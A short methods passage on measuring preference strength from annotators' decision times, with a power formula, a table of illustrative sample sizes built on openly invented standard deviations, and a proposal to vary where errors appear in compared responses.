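Each measure should put larger quality gaps in the right order more often than random numbers do. It should also stay the same when only the length changes, unless the repeated choices show that length has changed the preference.

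The number of judgments needed depends on how much unrelated variation the clock picks up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between the average times for two quality gaps, when times have a standard deviation of s, the researchers need about

15.7 × (s / d)²

judgments of each gap. The table uses invented standard deviations and the differences from the drift-diffusion examples.

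| What the clock measures | Difference d | Standard deviation s | Judgments per gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole latency | 0.8 s | 60 s | about 88,000 |
| Time after reading, if all the weighing is still to come | 0.8 s | 2 s | about 100 |
| Time after reading, if weighing began five seconds earlier | 0.12 s | 2 s | about 4,400 |

If deciding between two long texts takes longer than choosing between snacks, the differences in decision time could also be larger, and the experiment could need far fewer judgments. A pilot study could test this before anyone pays for thousands of them.

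The researchers should also vary where the errors appear. Annotators can settle on a preference long before they finish reading if a false sentence comes near the start of a response, but they have to do more of the weighing after the clock starts if it comes at the end. If the late error produces longer times but the same share of correct choices, the clock is measuring when people made up their minds, and a fast choice would not be good evidence of a strong preference.
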